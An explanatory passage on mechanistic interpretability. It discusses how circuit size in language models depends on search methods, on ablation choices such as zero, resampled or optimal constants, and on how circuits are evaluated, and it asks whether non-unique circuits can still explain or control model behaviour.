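NP-hardness concerns the worst possible network, and trained networks may be far easier. If a few units matter much more than the rest, as Rushing and Nanda say they do, simply ranking units by importance could come close to finding the smallest circuit. But nobody has shown how close it comes in a language model, so published circuit sizes are upper limits on the smallest size, and we don't know how far above it they are. More computing power would narrow that gap, but several circuits could still tie for smallest, as two do in the OR network.

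### How the replacement value changes the answer

The size of a circuit also depends on what replaces the removed units. Chen and colleagues ran ACDC on the name task with the same threshold and two kinds of replacement, changing the order of the heads between runs:

| Value given to removed edges | Average circuit | Accuracy | Edges in every run | Edges in any run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a different prompt | 353 edges (1.1%) | 90.75% | 174 | 608 |
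| Zero | 2,195 edges (6.8%) | 87.5% | 302 | 6,951 |

Using zeros also removes what the two prompts have in common, and the resulting circuits were six times as large, slightly less accurate and much less alike. The choice of search rule matters too, and probably explains why the two studies by Kervadec and colleagues reached different conclusions, first "dense" and then "sparse".

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose to replace each removed component with the constant that gives the ablated model the lowest average loss:

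a* = the value of a that minimises E[loss when the component's output is a]

Zero and the mean are constants too, so for a given circuit and set of inputs, the best constants can't give a higher loss than either. If a circuit only has to stay within a maximum loss, switching to the best constants can make the smallest sufficient circuit smaller or leave its size unchanged, but can't make it larger. Li and Janson report that using the best constants finds smaller circuits with lower loss. They argue that it is the natural way to measure importance because it limits the harm from feeding a model a strange value.

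However, optimal ablation needs a varied set of inputs. For a single input, the best constants could be the original activations, so the circuit would need no units. In the four-neuron network with u = 4 and v = 0, the constants 4, 3, 0 and 0 would give the exact output with no neurons kept, whereas zero ablation needed two neurons and mean ablation needed all four. Optimal ablation can therefore identify which units carry information that varies across a task, but it can't measure how much of a network one input uses.

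Even with the replacement fixed, researchers can test the same circuit in two ways. Some keep only the selected edges. Others keep every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected edge, which restores connections the search had rejected. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that the second test raised accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. If researchers use the second test but count only the selected edges, a circuit can seem both small and accurate even though it ran with many more edges.

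### What a non-unique circuit is good for

One reply is that a circuit needn't be unique to be useful. Méloux and colleagues compare this to physics, where two formulations of classical mechanics make identical predictions from different starting points. On this view, a circuit is a good explanation if people can use it to predict and control what the model does.

The copying experiments support the claim about prediction, since circuits found on prompts with common words also worked on prompts with rare ones. But those prompts differed only in vocabulary, and other circuits have failed after small changes in wording or in the people mentioned.

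Using circuits to control a model is more doubtful. If two circuits can each produce a harmful behaviour, deleting one leaves the behaviour intact. Deleting a circuit can also damage other behaviours. When Li and Subramani removed a task's circuit of heads and MLPs, chosen with a method based on averaged gradients, accuracy on that task fell by only 0.7 percentage points more than when they removed the circuits of other tasks. The circuits consisted largely of the same MLPs. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their task, but most of the neurons changed from one example to the next. With the same method, the neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4 per cent of a typical example's circuit.

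A second reply is that stricter tests should rule out most of the candidates, and there is some evidence for this. When Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on the name task and required only the right choice of name, the least similar pair of circuits shared 6 per cent of their edges. When they required a match with the full output distribution, the figure was 34 per cent. On a second task, predicting a variable name in Python documentation, it rose from 11 to 34 per cent. Chen and colleagues conclude that the stricter objective only makes the circuits seem stable, because it keeps edges that the task does not need. But those edges should count towards how much of a network one output uses, because the output is the whole distribution. Even under the stricter objective, two thirds of the edges in the least similar pair were in only one of the circuits.

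Méloux and colleagues recommend that an explanation also account for the parts it leaves out. Parameter decomposition similarly requires that any combination of unneeded parts be removable, but this rule doesn't determine which of two identical detectors belongs in the circuit. With h₁ in place, y stays at 1 whatever the strength of h₂, so h₁ alone passes the test, and so does h₂ alone. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because the two are the same size. A correct description of the network has to include both detectors and the fact that either one is enough.
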